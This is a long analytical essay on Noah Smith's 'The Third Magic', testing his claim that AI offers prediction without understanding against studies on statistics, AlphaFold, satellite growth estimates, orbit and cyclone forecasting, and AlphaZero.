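# Noah Smith's "The Third Magic": AI as prediction without understanding

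## What the essay argues and where the idea came from

Noah Smith, an economics writer and former Bloomberg columnist, publishes the newsletter Noahpinion. His essay *The Third Magic* (2023) appeared there on 1 January 2023, according to *Magic Mussolini* (2023), a digest of recommended reading from The Browser.

Smith argues that humanity has found three general ways of gaining power over the world. The first, which he calls history, is knowledge recorded in language, from farming manuals to family genealogies. The second is science, the search for simple principles that apply across domains. The third is AI, or more precisely black-box prediction, in which a model fitted to a lot of data predicts something correctly even though nobody can extract a law or mechanism from it. He wrote the essay a month after ChatGPT's release, partly in reaction to it, but he had been exploring the idea on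 his blog since 2014.

### What makes a model a black box

The models Smith has in mind are neural networks, which are long calculations with adjustable numbers called parameters. The input, such as the pixels of a photograph or the words of a sentence, goes in as a list of numbers. The first layer multiplies these by its parameters, adds up the results, applies a simple fixed rule such as turning negative totals into zero, and passes a new list to the next layer. The last layer's output is the prediction.

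The parameters start out random, so the first predictions are worthless. During training, a formula called the loss function measures how far each prediction is from the known answer. A procedure called backpropagation then works backwards through the layers to find which way to adjust each parameter to reduce the loss. Training changes all the parameters slightly in those directions, then repeats the process with more examples a very large number of times.

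Engineers can print out every parameter of the finished model, so in that sense the box is wide open. The trouble is that the numbers don't mean anything to a reader. Compare linear regression, the workhorse of older statistics, which predicts a quantity y from measured quantities x₁ to x_M:

y = b₀ + b₁x₁ + … + b_Mx_M + ε

Here the b's are the parameters and ε is random noise. If y is income and x₃ is years of schooling, b₃ is the extra income associated with one more year of school, holding the other variables fixed. Smith says ChatGPT has 175 billion parameters, which can't be interpreted individually in this way.

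### From 2014 to 2023

The idea began as a defence of economics. The columnist Pascal-Emmanuel Gobry had written that science means deriving predictive rules from controlled experiments, and that economics mostly fails this test. In October 2014, on Noahpinion, Smith replied that there are three big ways of understanding the world systematically. History records what happened, so people know, for example, that a harvest can fail. Experiments isolate causes. He put "empirics", the statistical study of many similar observations, between the two. He argued that history can be used anywhere but seldom shows why things happen, while experiments can rarely be used but teach a great deal when they can. Modern statistics was the newest of the three but explained less than experiments did. Smith thought this annoyed people about economics but shouldn't. The post doesn't mention AI, but it has the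 same pattern as the later essay, in which a newer tool applies more widely and explains less.

Smith first connected the idea to AI in an August 2017 post on Noahpinion about a paper by the statistician Leo Breiman, *Statistical Modeling* (2001). Breiman divided his profession into two cultures. The first, which he estimated included 98 percent of statisticians, assumes a formula for how nature produced the data and then estimates the formula's parameters. The second treats nature's mechanism as unknown and looks for any procedure that predicts well on data held back for testing.

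Breiman's favourite procedure was the random forest. A decision tree is a flowchart of questions that ends in a prediction. A random forest builds a hundred or so trees, each with some randomness, and predicts by majority vote. On a standard test of recognising letters, a single tree got 12.4 percent wrong and a forest got 3.4 percent wrong. Breiman gave the single tree an A+ for interpretability and the forest an F.

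Smith was impressed, and thought deep learning (neural networks with many layers) had since settled the matter in Breiman's favour. He wrote that it "looks like a magic spell" and might let people control the world without needing to understand it. He still recommended using more theory when the theory is reliable or when predicting situations far from the available data, and less when predicting small changes from familiar situations. In a postscript he admitted that he barely knew any machine learning, and that deep learning might already be less impenetrable than outsiders thought.

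By the 2023 essay, Smith had come to think that noting correlations differs little from noting the seasons, which makes it history, and that using observations to find laws is ordinary science. He therefore dropped empirics as a separate category and put AI third on his list. Economists also use natural experiments, situations in which a policy change or an accident separates cause from mere correlation, and they often establish that one thing causes another without learning why. Smith fitted these only partly into his scheme, calling the natural experiment its own sort of black-box algorithm. That stretches the term, because anyone can read and dispute the assumptions behind a natural experiment.

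### The argument in steps

1. Recorded knowledge makes tinkering stick. Animals make tools, Smith writes, but they don't collectively remember how. Once people can put a technique into words, and above all into writing, a discovery outlives its discoverer and others can build on it.
2. Science does more, because some of nature obeys simple laws. Balls rolling down a ramp in one man's house revealed laws that also govern the stars. A gunner who knows physics needs far less trial and error than one with a manual of past shots. That such laws exist at all is surprising, a point Smith takes from the physicist Eugene Wigner, in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Mathematics in the Natural Sciences* (1960).
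3. Language, minds, societies and economies have mostly resisted laws of this kind. Smith allows exceptions, such as auction theory, which predicts well what people will pay for advertising slots or radio spectrum. Chaos theory and complexity theory, in his view, brought insight but not much extra mastery.
4. Models can predict well without such laws. Breiman's comparisons are the first exhibit. The second is Halevy, Norvig and Pereira (2009), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Data*, where three Google researchers urged their colleagues to stop chasing elegant theories of language and rely on very large amounts of text. An incomplete grammar of English, they pointed out, already runs to more than 1,700 pages.
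5. The main aim of knowledge is control, meaning the ability to change the world to one's benefit. Understanding, for Smith, means having a simple general principle that applies in other domains, and its chief value is the control it brings.
6. So black-box prediction is a tool of its own. Smith expects people to go on calling it science for a while and thinks the label will confuse them.

His examples are ChatGPT, the protein-folding program AlphaFold and a study that predicts local economic growth from satellite pictures.

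Wigner supports step 2 well. Two rocks dropped together land together regardless of the place, the weather or who drops them, and Wigner finds it "not at all natural" that such regularities exist. Newton could verify his law of gravity to about 4 percent; it has since proved accurate to less than a ten-thousandth of a percent. But Smith overstates Wigner's view when he says Wigner postulated that some domains may never yield simple principles. Wigner feared that a convincing theory of biology or consciousness might contradict physics, a fear that presupposes somebody could find such a theory. He ends by hoping that mathematics will prove as apt in "wide branches of learning". Step 3 therefore has to rely on the track record of linguistics, psychology and macroeconomics. That record is decent evidence, though a failure to find laws so far is weaker evidence than a reason why there can't be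 any.

Smith makes a bigger mistake in saying that Breiman, like himself, puts control ahead of understanding. Breiman wrote that data analysis has two goals, prediction and information about how nature connects inputs to outputs, and he thought black boxes served both. In one example, he predicted survival from 19 measurements on each of 155 hepatitis patients. Guessing that everyone survives is wrong 20.6 percent of the time. Logistic regression, the usual formula for yes-or-no outcomes, was wrong 17.4 percent of the time and a random forest 12.3 percent. Breiman then scrambled one measurement at a time and checked how much worse the forest did. The regression had ranked the 7th and 11th measurements highest, but the 12th and 17th mattered most to the forest, and using either of those alone gave an error of 14.3 percent.

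So Breiman learned more about the disease from the less readable model. He also warned against trusting a formula just because it is readable. There are about 140,000 ways to choose five of 30 variables for a regression, and many of the resulting equations fit almost equally well but differ in which variables appear important. None of this is understanding in Smith's sense, because a ranking of blood tests isn't a principle that can be applied to another disease. But the stark choice between control and understanding is Smith's own, and he can't cite Breiman as support for it.

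Smith's use of "generalising" also shifts somewhat. Newton's laws let people generalise from planets to artillery shells, which is a jump between domains. A language model generalises from old conversations to new ones. That is impressive, and a table of past conversations could never do it, but it is generalisation within one domain. On the evidence Smith gives, his third magic replaces laws for generalising within a domain, but not across domains.

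Smith concedes that without a law, people can't easily anticipate when the model will fail. It may have fitted quirks of its training data that don't recur (overfitting), or it may encounter a rare kind of case that the data hardly covered. He expects failures "at fundamentally unpredictable times", but argues that even such power is real. When he reposted the essay in 2025, he sounded more worried and imagined people wandering among "capricious gods". He also noted that the same prompt gives a different video every time. But randomness is separate from opacity, since a roulette wheel is unpredictable even though people understand how it works.

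The repost also shows that Smith did not mean AI to replace science. He had asked OpenAI's model GPT-5 for a critique, and one of its criticisms was that the three magics read like successive eras. Smith called its main criticism misplaced and said he had made clear that the three methods are usually complements. He came close to saying this in 2023, when he wrote that black-box prediction is different from science and neither better nor worse, but he did not say it plainly until 2025. In 2014 he had used the word "complement" for statistics and experiments.

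### How many magics?

The economist Brad DeLong praised the essay at once, as possibly better than anything he had read in 2022, and disputed the count. In *How Many Magics to Human Prosperity & Progress?*, which reprints that first reply with later comments, DeLong lists five magics before AI:

- eyes, hands and brains, which let people plan and use tools
- language, through which a band of fifty soon shares whatever one member knows
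- writing, which extends that sharing to the living and the dead everywhere
- exchange, beginning with gifts and growing into the market economy, which lets specialists work together
- science

AI would be the sixth magic, if it qualifies. DeLong describes it as using huge amounts of data and very flexible formulas to sort situations very finely by their resemblance to earlier ones. He finds it hard to imagine that brains do anything else, which is a reason to take the method seriously. But the other five changed the world, and he didn't think there was yet proof that AI would. In his 2025 comments he was more skeptical, and thought "AI" was as likely to be a wishful label as a real sixth magic.

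DeLong and Smith are partly answering different questions. DeLong is listing what made people prosperous, while Smith promised a narrower list of ways to learn about the world, which hands and markets don't fit well. But Smith invited the longer list by crediting humanity's material success largely to just two innovations. A reader commenting on Noahpinion (2023) made the same point about trade, arguing that knowing how to make something doesn't help without customers. The reader's example was the potter's wheel, which disappeared from Britain after Rome fell because the population had become too sparse and distrustful to keep full-time potters in work.

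Other readers criticized Smith's account of the first magic. One thought he dismissed oral tradition too quickly, since between 100 and 300 million people were alive by the start of the common era, before writing was widespread enough to explain that number. Smith had included oral tradition, though he called it "very lossy". Under the 2025 repost, a professional historian objected more sharply that craftsmen almost never wrote down their techniques. They taught them orally to chosen successors, the historian said, and many processes were first recorded when somebody wanted a patent. Another reader pointed to chimpanzees that pass tool-making from one generation to the next.

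These objections weaken Smith's emphasis on writing more than his category, which covers anything recorded in language, spoken or written. They also show that he passes over how old control without understanding is. Thousands of years ago, a bronze-smith who had learned the trade from a master could control metal without knowing any chemistry. If AI adds anything, it must be the ability to handle many varied new cases that no craftsman's experience covers.

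DeLong's second doubt was about the size of AI's impact. In 2022 he could fairly say that AI had changed little, but by late 2026 more than a billion people use it and it has settled famous open problems in mathematics. That makes AI important, but not necessarily a new *kind* of tool. *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* (2025), an article in *Science*, compares large models to earlier systems that transformed how societies handle information. On that view, a chatbot looks like a very powerful extension of Smith's first magic, a new way to store and pass on what people have already written. This description fits language models better than AlphaFold, whose useful output is protein shapes that nobody had recorded.

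### AlphaFold and the role of theory

Andrews (2025) raises a different challenge in *The Immortal Science of ML*, arguing that no model learns from data alone. The paper criticizes the "theory-free ideal", the belief that machine learning can draw conclusions from data without theory. Its targets include Chris Anderson's 2008 *Wired* article on the end of theory and several philosophers, but it is not a reply to Smith. Andrews argues that machine learning is induction, which means reasoning from observed cases to unobserved ones. Philosophers since Hume have held that observations never justify that step without some background assumption, so machine learning needs assumptions too.

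Andrews adds a mathematical result, the "no free lunch" theorems. They show that if every possible pattern in the world were equally likely, all learning methods would do equally well on new cases, averaged over those patterns. A method that works must therefore suit the patterns that actually occur, and whoever chooses it is making an assumption about what those patterns are.

AlphaFold is a good test because Smith and Andrews both use it. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a three-dimensional shape, which determines what the protein does. Biologists can read the sequence of amino acids from DNA fairly easily, but predicting the shape from the sequence is very hard because distant parts of the chain attract and repel one another in many ways at once. Smith sees AlphaFold's success at this as a clear case of prediction getting ahead of traditional science, and he quotes the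 biologist Mohammed AlQuraishi on the "existential angst" it caused in the field.

Andrews describes how much biology went into the second version, AlphaFold 2, before it learned anything:

| Stage | What the designers supplied |
|---|---|
| Input | The protein's sequence lined up with those of its evolutionary relatives, and known structures of a few similar proteins |
| Architecture | A purpose-built network that tracks relations between pairs of amino acids and refines them over 48 blocks, feeding its draft structure back in for further rounds |
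| Loss function | Penalties for wrongly oriented amino acids and for chemical bonds with impossible geometry |
| Evaluation | Comparison with structures that laboratories had determined by experiment |

The first row contains the cleverest idea, which is older than AlphaFold. If changes at two distant positions in the chain tend to occur together, those positions probably touch in the folded protein, because a mutation in one calls for an adjustment in the other. This use of evolutionary theory makes predicting a protein's structure feasible, though still difficult.

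The designers could not supply the rule that turns all this into a shape. AlphaFold learned that rule from known structures, and it is stored in the program's parameters, where nobody can read it as a law. So Andrews is right that the program is full of theory, and Smith is right that its last and hardest step is a black box. They disagree less than it seems, because Andrews counts any knowledge or concept of the subject as theory, while Smith is talking about simple laws. His argument requires only that there was no such law for the step that makes the prediction.

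AlphaFold is evidence against treating the third magic as a separate tool. Its databases are history in Smith's sense, its treatment of evolution and chemical bonds is science, and the black box works on what these two provide. Breiman worked in a similar way. In the 1970s he built a program to detect chlorine in chemical compounds from their mass spectra, the pattern of fragments that a molecule breaks into. Standard statistical methods worked poorly on the data. He then studied the known signs of chlorine and turned them into 1,500 yes-or-no questions for a decision tree, which reached 95 percent accuracy.

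Andrews also describes a case where people tried to do without theory. Biologists who study gene activity in single cells often reduce data with a vast number of dimensions to a flat map, and they like the method because it seems free of human preconceptions. Tara Chari and Lior Pachter tried it on data whose shape they already knew. The true structure was unrecognisable on the map, and groupings appeared that weren't in the data. This is a fair warning to biologists, but it does little to weaken Smith's argument, because those maps make no predictions that anyone can check against an answer, whereas AlphaFold's predictions had to match structures from the laboratory.

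Smith has since made light of the essay. In 2026 he published a long conversation with Anthropic's chatbot Claude about the future of science, and a reader dismissed the conversation as made-up nonsense. Replying in the comments on his blog, Noahpinion, Smith asked whether the reader knew "The Third Magic", which he called "an uncritical flight of fancy" that he had enjoyed writing. He had introduced the 2023 version just as lightly, predicting that it would fail as his 2014 attempt had. But he has never withdrawn the idea, and his claim in the 2025 preface that every scientist "must now be, to some degree, a spellcaster" goes further than the original essay.

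## Whether prediction without a law gives control

Smith's argument requires that prediction give control, but he spends little time on this step. On Noahpinion he suggested that within a decade or two AI might turn macroeconomics into "something we can anticipate — and therefore, something we can control". His evidence that anticipating the economy would let us control it was the study that estimates local economic growth from satellite pictures.

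### The satellite study

In *Using Neural Networks to Predict Microspatial Economic Growth* (2022), Khachiyan, Thomas and colleagues trained a neural network on daytime satellite images of American urban areas. They cut the images into squares 1.2 or 2.4 kilometres wide and matched each square with census figures for income and population. Asphalt, grass and roofing reflect light differently, and the network learned which materials and shapes go with which figures. The team trained it on about half of the urban areas, tuned it on a fifth and ran the final test on the rest, which it had never seen.

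Smith quoted the scores from that test, which were an R² of 0.85 to 0.91 for levels of income and population and 0.32 to 0.46 for changes over ten years. R² compares a model's errors with those of a person who guesses the average every time:

R² = 1 − (the model's squared errors, added up) / (the squared errors from always guessing the average)

A perfect model scores 1, guessing the average scores 0, and a model that does worse than that gets a negative score. The network's best scores came from versions that also received census data about each area's starting point, but its scores for change are still impressive. For income growth in the larger squares, it scored 0.40, while the brightness of lights at night, a common substitute for missing economic data, scored 0.10.

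But Smith misread these scores when he wrote of predicting the growth of a few city blocks ten years ahead "with even 30% or 40% accuracy". R² isn't a percentage of correct answers. More importantly, the network estimated growth between 2000 and 2010 from changes in the images over the same period, so it measured past growth rather than predicting future growth. This is valuable where census data are missing or rare.

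The team did test a version of the model on later years, using the larger squares:

| What the network estimated | Income | Population |
|---|---|---|
| Level in a later year (2017 for income, 2020 for population) | 0.89 | 0.92 |
| Change over a later decade (2007–2017, 2010–2020) | −0.04 | 0.20 |
| Change from 2000 to the later year | 0.42 | 0.50 |

The high scores for levels are less impressive than they look, since rich or crowded neighbourhoods mostly stay that way. The scores for change since 2000 include the decade the network trained on, in largely the same places. The later decade alone is the hard test. The network was modestly useful for population in that decade, but for income it did slightly worse than guessing the average, even though it had the later images. Khachiyan and colleagues suggest two explanations but couldn't separate them. The income data were poorer, and the recovery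 from the Great Recession was slow, with growth coming more from falling unemployment than from new buildings. If the recession is to blame, that weakens Smith's hope that such tools would tame business cycles.

A reader commenting on Noahpinion in 2023 complained that the study had only fitted past data and predicted nothing. The complaint is partly right, because estimating growth in unseen cities is more than fitting but isn't forecasting. The reader also argued that publishing a good forecast would invalidate it, because officials would send money to areas expected to decline and speculators would bid up land in areas expected to boom, and concluded that such models must stay secret. A forecast from a sound economic theory would have the same problem. If officials read a forecast of decline and prevent the decline, the forecast is wrong but people get the control that Smith cares about.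 To do this, the officials have to know what would prevent the decline.

### Prediction and causal effect

GPT-5 raised this problem in the critique that Smith printed on Noahpinion, writing that black-box models are good at P(Y|X), while policy needs P(Y|do(X)). P(Y|X) is the probability of Y in cases where X happens to be present, and P(Y|do(X)) is the probability of Y if somebody makes X happen. The causal effect is the difference in the probability of Y between acting and not acting.

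An invented example shows how far apart the two can be. A city has 100 booming blocks, which grow 10 percent without a road, and 100 stagnant blocks, which don't grow at all. A road adds one percentage point in either kind. The city has built most of its roads where business was already good:

| | Booming blocks | Stagnant blocks | Average growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| With a road | 80 blocks at 11% | 20 blocks at 1% | 9% |
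| Without a road | 20 blocks at 10% | 80 blocks at 0% | 2% |

A model given only whether each block has a road will predict 9 percent growth for blocks with roads and 2 percent for the others. Those are the best possible predictions from that information. But a mayor who infers from this 7-point gap that a road adds 7 points of growth, and builds one in each of the 80 stagnant blocks that lack it, will raise their growth only from 0 to 1 percent. A larger sample wouldn't help, because the gap would still be 7 points with two million blocks in the same proportions.

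Recording which blocks were booming beforehand would help. Among booming blocks, those with roads grow 11 percent and those without grow 10 percent. Among stagnant blocks, the figures are 1 and 0 percent, so both comparisons show the true effect of one percentage point. But somebody has to know to make this comparison, and blocks in a real city also differ in many other ways. The alternative is to assign roads by lottery. If 50 blocks of each kind get one, blocks with roads grow 6 percent on average and those without grow 5 percent.

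In a natural experiment, researchers find a case where something was assigned as if at random, instead of assigning it themselves. For example, a state might have paid for roads on only one side of an old boundary, where the blocks on both sides were otherwise alike. GPT-5 objected to Smith's calling such experiments black boxes, because anyone can check whether the two sides were alike. It also distinguished a causal effect from a mechanism, which partly supports Smith's view. The comparison could show that a road adds a point of growth without showing whether it does so through cheaper deliveries, easier commuting or more customers. People can therefore control things they can't explain, but they still need to know a causal effect, which accurate prediction alone doesn't provide.

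Smith replies to GPT-5 that the three methods are usually complements, but this doesn't answer the point about policy. Khachiyan and colleagues, whom he cites, are more careful. They propose uses in regional policy, transport and disaster relief, as Smith says, but mainly for measuring what happened after a subsidy, a new subway line or a flood. Researchers would still have to work out what caused the changes.

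### When prediction is enough

Many useful decisions avoid the problem because the causal knowledge is already available. Someone deciding whether to carry an umbrella knows that it keeps off rain and that carrying it won't change the weather, so they only need to know the chance of rain.

Prediction is also enough when people can test many designs. Suppose a model picks the 50 most promising of 10,000 possible drugs, and a laboratory tests them. Each test is an intervention, so the laboratory finds out directly what the drug does. A wrong prediction wastes one test. Programs such as AlphaFold suit this work because people can test their output before relying on it.

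GPT-5 gave four conditions for relying on prediction without understanding: the world stays roughly the same, feedback is quick and cheap, failures aren't catastrophic, and people are making small adjustments rather than redesigning the system. It listed aviation safety and economic stabilisation as cases that still require theory. The list is sensible and resembles Smith's own advice from 2017, but it doesn't specify how much a case can differ from familiar ones before a model's predictions fail. Researchers have measured this for planets and storms.

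### Orbits without gravity

Kepler's laws described only orbits, while Newton's laws, Smith's standard example of understanding, applied to much more. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested whether a neural network that predicts orbits would learn anything like Newton's law. They simulated ten million sequences of planets orbiting a sun and trained the network to predict each planet's next position from earlier positions alone. Its predictions had an R² above 0.9999 on solar systems it hadn't seen.

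They then asked for something that Newton could have given them, the gravitational force on each planet:

F = G m₁m₂ / r²

Here m₁ and m₂ are the masses of the planet and the sun, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. After the team trained the network a little further on 1 percent of the true forces in our own solar system, it predicted the rest badly. The team also trained the network further on forces from 10,000 simulated systems, then used symbolic regression, which searches for a formula that reproduces a set of numbers, to find the rule its predictions followed. Symbolic regression produced a different nonsensical formula for each of five samples of solar systems. In one, the force was proportional to cos(cos(2.19m₁)), so distance made no difference. For a comparison model that received the masses, relative positions and relative velocities directly, symbolic regression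 found Newton's formula every time.

The comparison is a little unfair. A light planet's path hardly depends on its own mass, so a network that is given only positions has little chance of working that mass out. But the distances can be calculated from the positions, and three of the five formulas leave distance out. Vafa and colleagues found a similar shortcut in networks trained on records of the board game Othello, which learned only as much about the board as they needed to predict the next move. When a network was made to reconstruct the board, it often misplaced pieces, but the reconstructed board still allowed the same legal moves as the real one.

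This is strong evidence for Smith's claim that near-perfect prediction can exist without a law. The orbit network could predict where a planet will be, but without a law it would be no use for planning a rocket burn, which requires knowing how forces change a path. The network was small, with 109 million parameters, and was trained only on orbits, so a larger or differently designed one might do better. Vafa and colleagues mention earlier researchers who recovered the law of gravity from orbital data after building Newton's laws of motion into their network.

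### Storms stronger than the training data

Weather is a harder and more practical test. Conventional forecasting programs solve equations for the motion of the atmosphere. AI weather models instead learn from decades of past weather to predict the atmosphere's next state, usually six or twelve hours later, and repeat that step to forecast days ahead.

*Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?* (Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues, 2025) tests whether an AI weather model can forecast a storm stronger than any it was trained on. The researchers trained FourCastNet, an early AI weather model, from scratch on data from 1979 to 2015, leaving out every sample with a tropical cyclone of about Category 3 or above. These samples made up a quarter of the data. For comparison, they trained another version on data that kept all the strong storms but had a quarter of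 the samples removed at random. They tested both versions on 20 Category 5 storms from 2018 to 2023.

A cyclone is stronger when the pressure at its centre is lower. The training data for the version without strong storms included no tropical pressure below 988 hectopascals, and the test storms fell below 970. The comparison version forecast this drop fairly well, though it tended to make the storms too weak. The version without strong storms barely forecast pressures below 980. When the researchers started it from a storm that was already below 988, it forecast that the storm would weaken.

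Smith had conceded that such failures are hard to foresee, and this one was especially well hidden. The two versions were about equally good at predicting ordinary weather, weaker storms and the paths of cyclones, so the usual scores didn't reveal the problem. The forecast itself contained no warning either. People relying on it would have prepared for a much milder hurricane than the one that arrived.

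Other results in the same study support Smith's argument better. When the researchers removed strong storms from only the North Atlantic or only the western Pacific, the model still forecast many Category 5 storms there because it had learned from similar ones in other oceans. Even the fully trained version, which forecast Category 5 storms fairly well, violated a basic balance between wind and pressure near their centres. So a model can apply what it learned in one place to another, even if its forecasts violate the physics, provided it has seen something that works the same way. Storms outside the tropics didn't help, although their pressures were just as low, because different processes drive them.

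### The best case for Smith

AI forecasting has since improved a great deal. *Operational tropical cyclone forecasting with AI* (Alet, Andersson and colleagues, 2026) describes Google DeepMind's WeatherNext Cyclones, a model trained on global weather data and a database of nearly 5,000 observed cyclones. It produces an ensemble of 50 or more forecasts that represent the range of what could happen. For storms in 2023 and 2024, its average forecast of a cyclone's position five days ahead was off by 230 kilometres, compared with 370 kilometres for the leading physics-based ensemble, from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts. That gives people about 30 more hours of warning at the same accuracy. The AI model's wind speed forecasts three days ahead were also 3.75 knots more accurate than those of HAFS, a specialised American hurricane model. Conventional models had taken about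 ten years to improve by that much.

DeepMind's model has done just as well in live use. *The AI Model that Continues to Blow Away the Competition* (Lowry, 2026) reported that through early September 2026 it had predicted storm tracks in the Atlantic and the eastern and central Pacific better than any other publicly available model. It also beat the US National Hurricane Center's official track forecasts, by up to 30 percent at five days. On intensity it only matched the Center, and a method that combines several models and corrects their biases did best. *How AI is transforming hurricane forecasts* (Meszaros, 2026) reported that in October, conventional models first predicted that Hurricane Isaias would head towards southeastern Louisiana. DeepMind's model predicted from the start that it would head for the western Florida Panhandle, where it came ashore.

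Researchers have disputed throughout 2026 whether AI also does better on record-breaking weather. Zhang and colleagues found that three AI models underestimated record heat, cold and wind, and did worse the further a record was broken. In *Beyond the record*, Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues (2026) reply that this is weak evidence about whether AI can handle unprecedented weather. The three models each give a single forecast, and a model trained to minimise squared error learns to predict the average of the possible outcomes. If there is a one-in-ten chance of 44°C and otherwise it will be 38°C, the best single forecast by that measure is 38.6°C, which is 5.4°C too low if the temperature reaches 44°C. An ensemble of forecasts can do better by putting about a tenth of them at 44°C.

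Van Velthoven and colleagues therefore compared four AI ensembles with the European Centre's, using scores that count false alarms as well as missed records. The AI models were better on heat and cold records set on land in 2022, at almost every forecast length and regardless of how far the record was exceeded. For wind, their advantage shrank as records became more extreme. Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat*, also found that AI ensembles were clearly better on extreme heat, and measurements from weather stations supported this.

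For models that give a single forecast, whether AI or physics does better depends on how the forecasts are scored. According to *Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?* (2026), the physics-based model typically does better when researchers count only cases where an extreme occurred, and AI generally does better when false alarms are worse than misses. *Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events* (2026) finds that AI forecasts contain more information in most settings.

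None of this refutes the cyclone experiment. The 2022 records were local and monthly. A record for May in one town might be a normal temperature in July, or in May further south, so the AI models had probably seen something like it, whereas Sun and colleagues had removed strong tropical cyclones everywhere from the training data. Peak winds also remain a weak point for models that learn only from coarse weather maps. In *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?*, Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues (2026) found that FGN, another DeepMind model, gave more accurate locations than the European Centre's ensemble for about 90 percent of the 2025 cyclones they scored, but tended to make the strongest winds too weak. WeatherNext Cyclones does better on intensity largely because its training included the recorded strength of real storms, including the kind that the experiment removed.

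These forecasts also still depend on physics. WeatherNext Cyclones starts each forecast from the European Centre's estimate of the current atmosphere, which combines observations with a physics-based model, and it was trained on decades of such estimates. Alet and colleagues found that averaging its intensity forecasts with those of conventional models worked better than using the conventional models alone, and they stress that the conventional models still add substantial value.

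Still, this example strongly supports Smith. Nobody has extracted a new law of cyclones from the model, yet it gives people an extra day to board up windows and leave. By Smith's definition that is control, since they change what happens to them. As with carrying an umbrella, they protect themselves without changing the weather. To weaken a hurricane, say by seeding its clouds, people would need to know what the seeding does, and past weather contains very few attempts from which a model could learn that.

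## Whether people can learn what the models have found

Nobody has extracted a law of cyclones from DeepMind's model, but perhaps somebody could. In 2023, on Noahpinion, Smith advised against a "probably fruitless" quest to make AI fully interpretable. He was less sure in the 2025 preface. Without a "huge breakthrough" in interpreting the models, he wrote, technology will be more powerful but less reliable, like the holodeck in *Star Trek*, a simulation room where the crew's requests often lead to disaster.

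He gave a reason for his pessimism in Noahpinion's *A conversation with Claude* (2026). He argued that human science works by compressing phenomena into formulas that people can easily use and pass on, but that nature may also contain stable, useful patterns too complex for a person to hold in mind or even notice. He called these "Cloud Laws". His best example was language, which models learned to use although nobody had ever written down simple laws for it. He expected AI to find more such patterns in biology and materials science, but thought it probably couldn't explain them to people, just as a dog will never understand quantum mechanics.

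### What compressibility means

Kepler's third law shows what Smith means by compression. For anything that orbits the sun,

P² = a³

where P is the time one orbit takes, in years, and a is the average distance from the sun, counting the Earth's distance as 1. Mars has a = 1.524, so a³ is 3.54 and P is its square root, 1.88 years. A table of a thousand such bodies, with a distance and a period for each, contains 2,000 numbers. Anyone who knows the law can throw away the thousand periods and keep one line instead. The law also gives the period of a body that nobody has discovered yet.

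More generally, a rule compresses data if

length of the rule + length of the corrections it needs < length of the data

A list of winning lottery numbers fails this test, because no rule for producing the list is shorter than the list itself. A network that correctly predicts new cases must have found some regularity, but its rule consists of its parameters, which may number in the billions. That can still count as compression if the data are longer than the rule. Smith's stricter standard is whether one person could write the pattern down and teach it to another.

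By that standard, a model's size proves little about whether a short law exists. The network in the orbit experiment had 109 million parameters, yet Newton's laws give the same orbits in a few lines. The Kolmogorov complexity of a piece of data is the length of the shortest computer program that produces it, and mathematicians have proved that no general method can calculate this length. Failing to find a short law doesn't show that there is none.

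Smith's argument runs together three possibilities:

- There is no short law.
- There is a short law, but nobody has extracted it.
- There is a short law, but no human could follow it.

Smith's point about compressibility concerns patterns that no short law describes. The comparison with a dog illustrates a different problem, because the basic equation of quantum mechanics fits on one line, but a dog can't follow an equation of any length. People may have limits like that too, but they can write, calculate and divide a problem among specialists, so the comparison alone is a weak reason to think they have reached those limits.

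A reader commenting on Noahpinion in 2023 had taken the opposite view, that AI might be discovering deep principles it can't yet explain, and that work on interpretable AI might draw them out. The reader argued that the models couldn't predict anything unless there were some regularity. That is correct, but a regularity can be real and still take a billion numbers to state. Claude suggested a more modest version to Smith, in which black boxes find patterns that people later compress into laws. Smith thought that such models should rediscover simple patterns like Newton's laws along the way, though the small orbit network didn't.

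Smith also thought many Cloud Laws might be too fragile to add much to what simple laws already provide, and he guessed that AI might only double the power of natural science. Claude explained the fragility by suggesting that simple laws are short because they hold under a very wide range of conditions. If so, any short law inside a model is worth extracting even when the model already predicts well, because it is more likely to keep working when conditions change.

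### What grandmasters learned from AlphaZero

The clearest evidence that people can learn something new from a model comes from chess. AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind program, learned the game by playing against itself and became far stronger than any human. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) looked for concepts that the program used and people didn't.

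AlphaZero's network turns each position into long lists of numbers, called activations. The program also looks ahead, comparing many possible continuations before it moves. The researchers took the continuation it preferred and some worse ones that it had considered, and searched for a list of weights v such that

v · z⁺ ≥ v · z⁻ at every step

where z⁺ and z⁻ are the activations along the preferred and the worse continuation, and the dot means multiplying the lists entry by entry and adding up the results. Many lists of weights satisfy this, so the researchers chose the one whose entries had the smallest total size. Most of its entries are then zero, which keeps the concept as simple as possible.

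To test whether each candidate concept could be taught, the team took an earlier version of AlphaZero that chose the final version's move in fewer than 20 percent of the concept's positions. They trained it on some of those positions and checked whether it improved on the others. This test eliminated 97.6 percent of the candidates. The team then dropped 27.1 percent of the rest because human games could account for them about as well as AlphaZero's own games.

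Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, tried puzzles based on the surviving concepts. They then studied AlphaZero's solutions and tried new puzzles based on the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

| Grandmaster | Correct before studying | Correct after studying |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
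| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together the grandmasters went from 25 percent to 47 percent. They improved on 8 of the 13 concepts, stayed level on 3 and got worse on 2. This is promising, but the numbers are small. No grandmaster studied unrelated AlphaZero moves for comparison, so part of the gain may come from learning to expect strange moves. Schut and colleagues acknowledge this, though they point out that players at this level look for strange moves anyway.

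In one puzzle, the grandmaster moved a bishop to a natural square in the centre. AlphaZero first moved it two squares further, which provoked Black into advancing a pawn, and then retreated it to the square the grandmaster had chosen. The pawn's advance exposed Black's king just enough for White to give up the queen a few moves later and come out ahead. Without that advance, White would have been losing. The grandmaster solved none of the four puzzles for this concept before studying and two of four afterwards.

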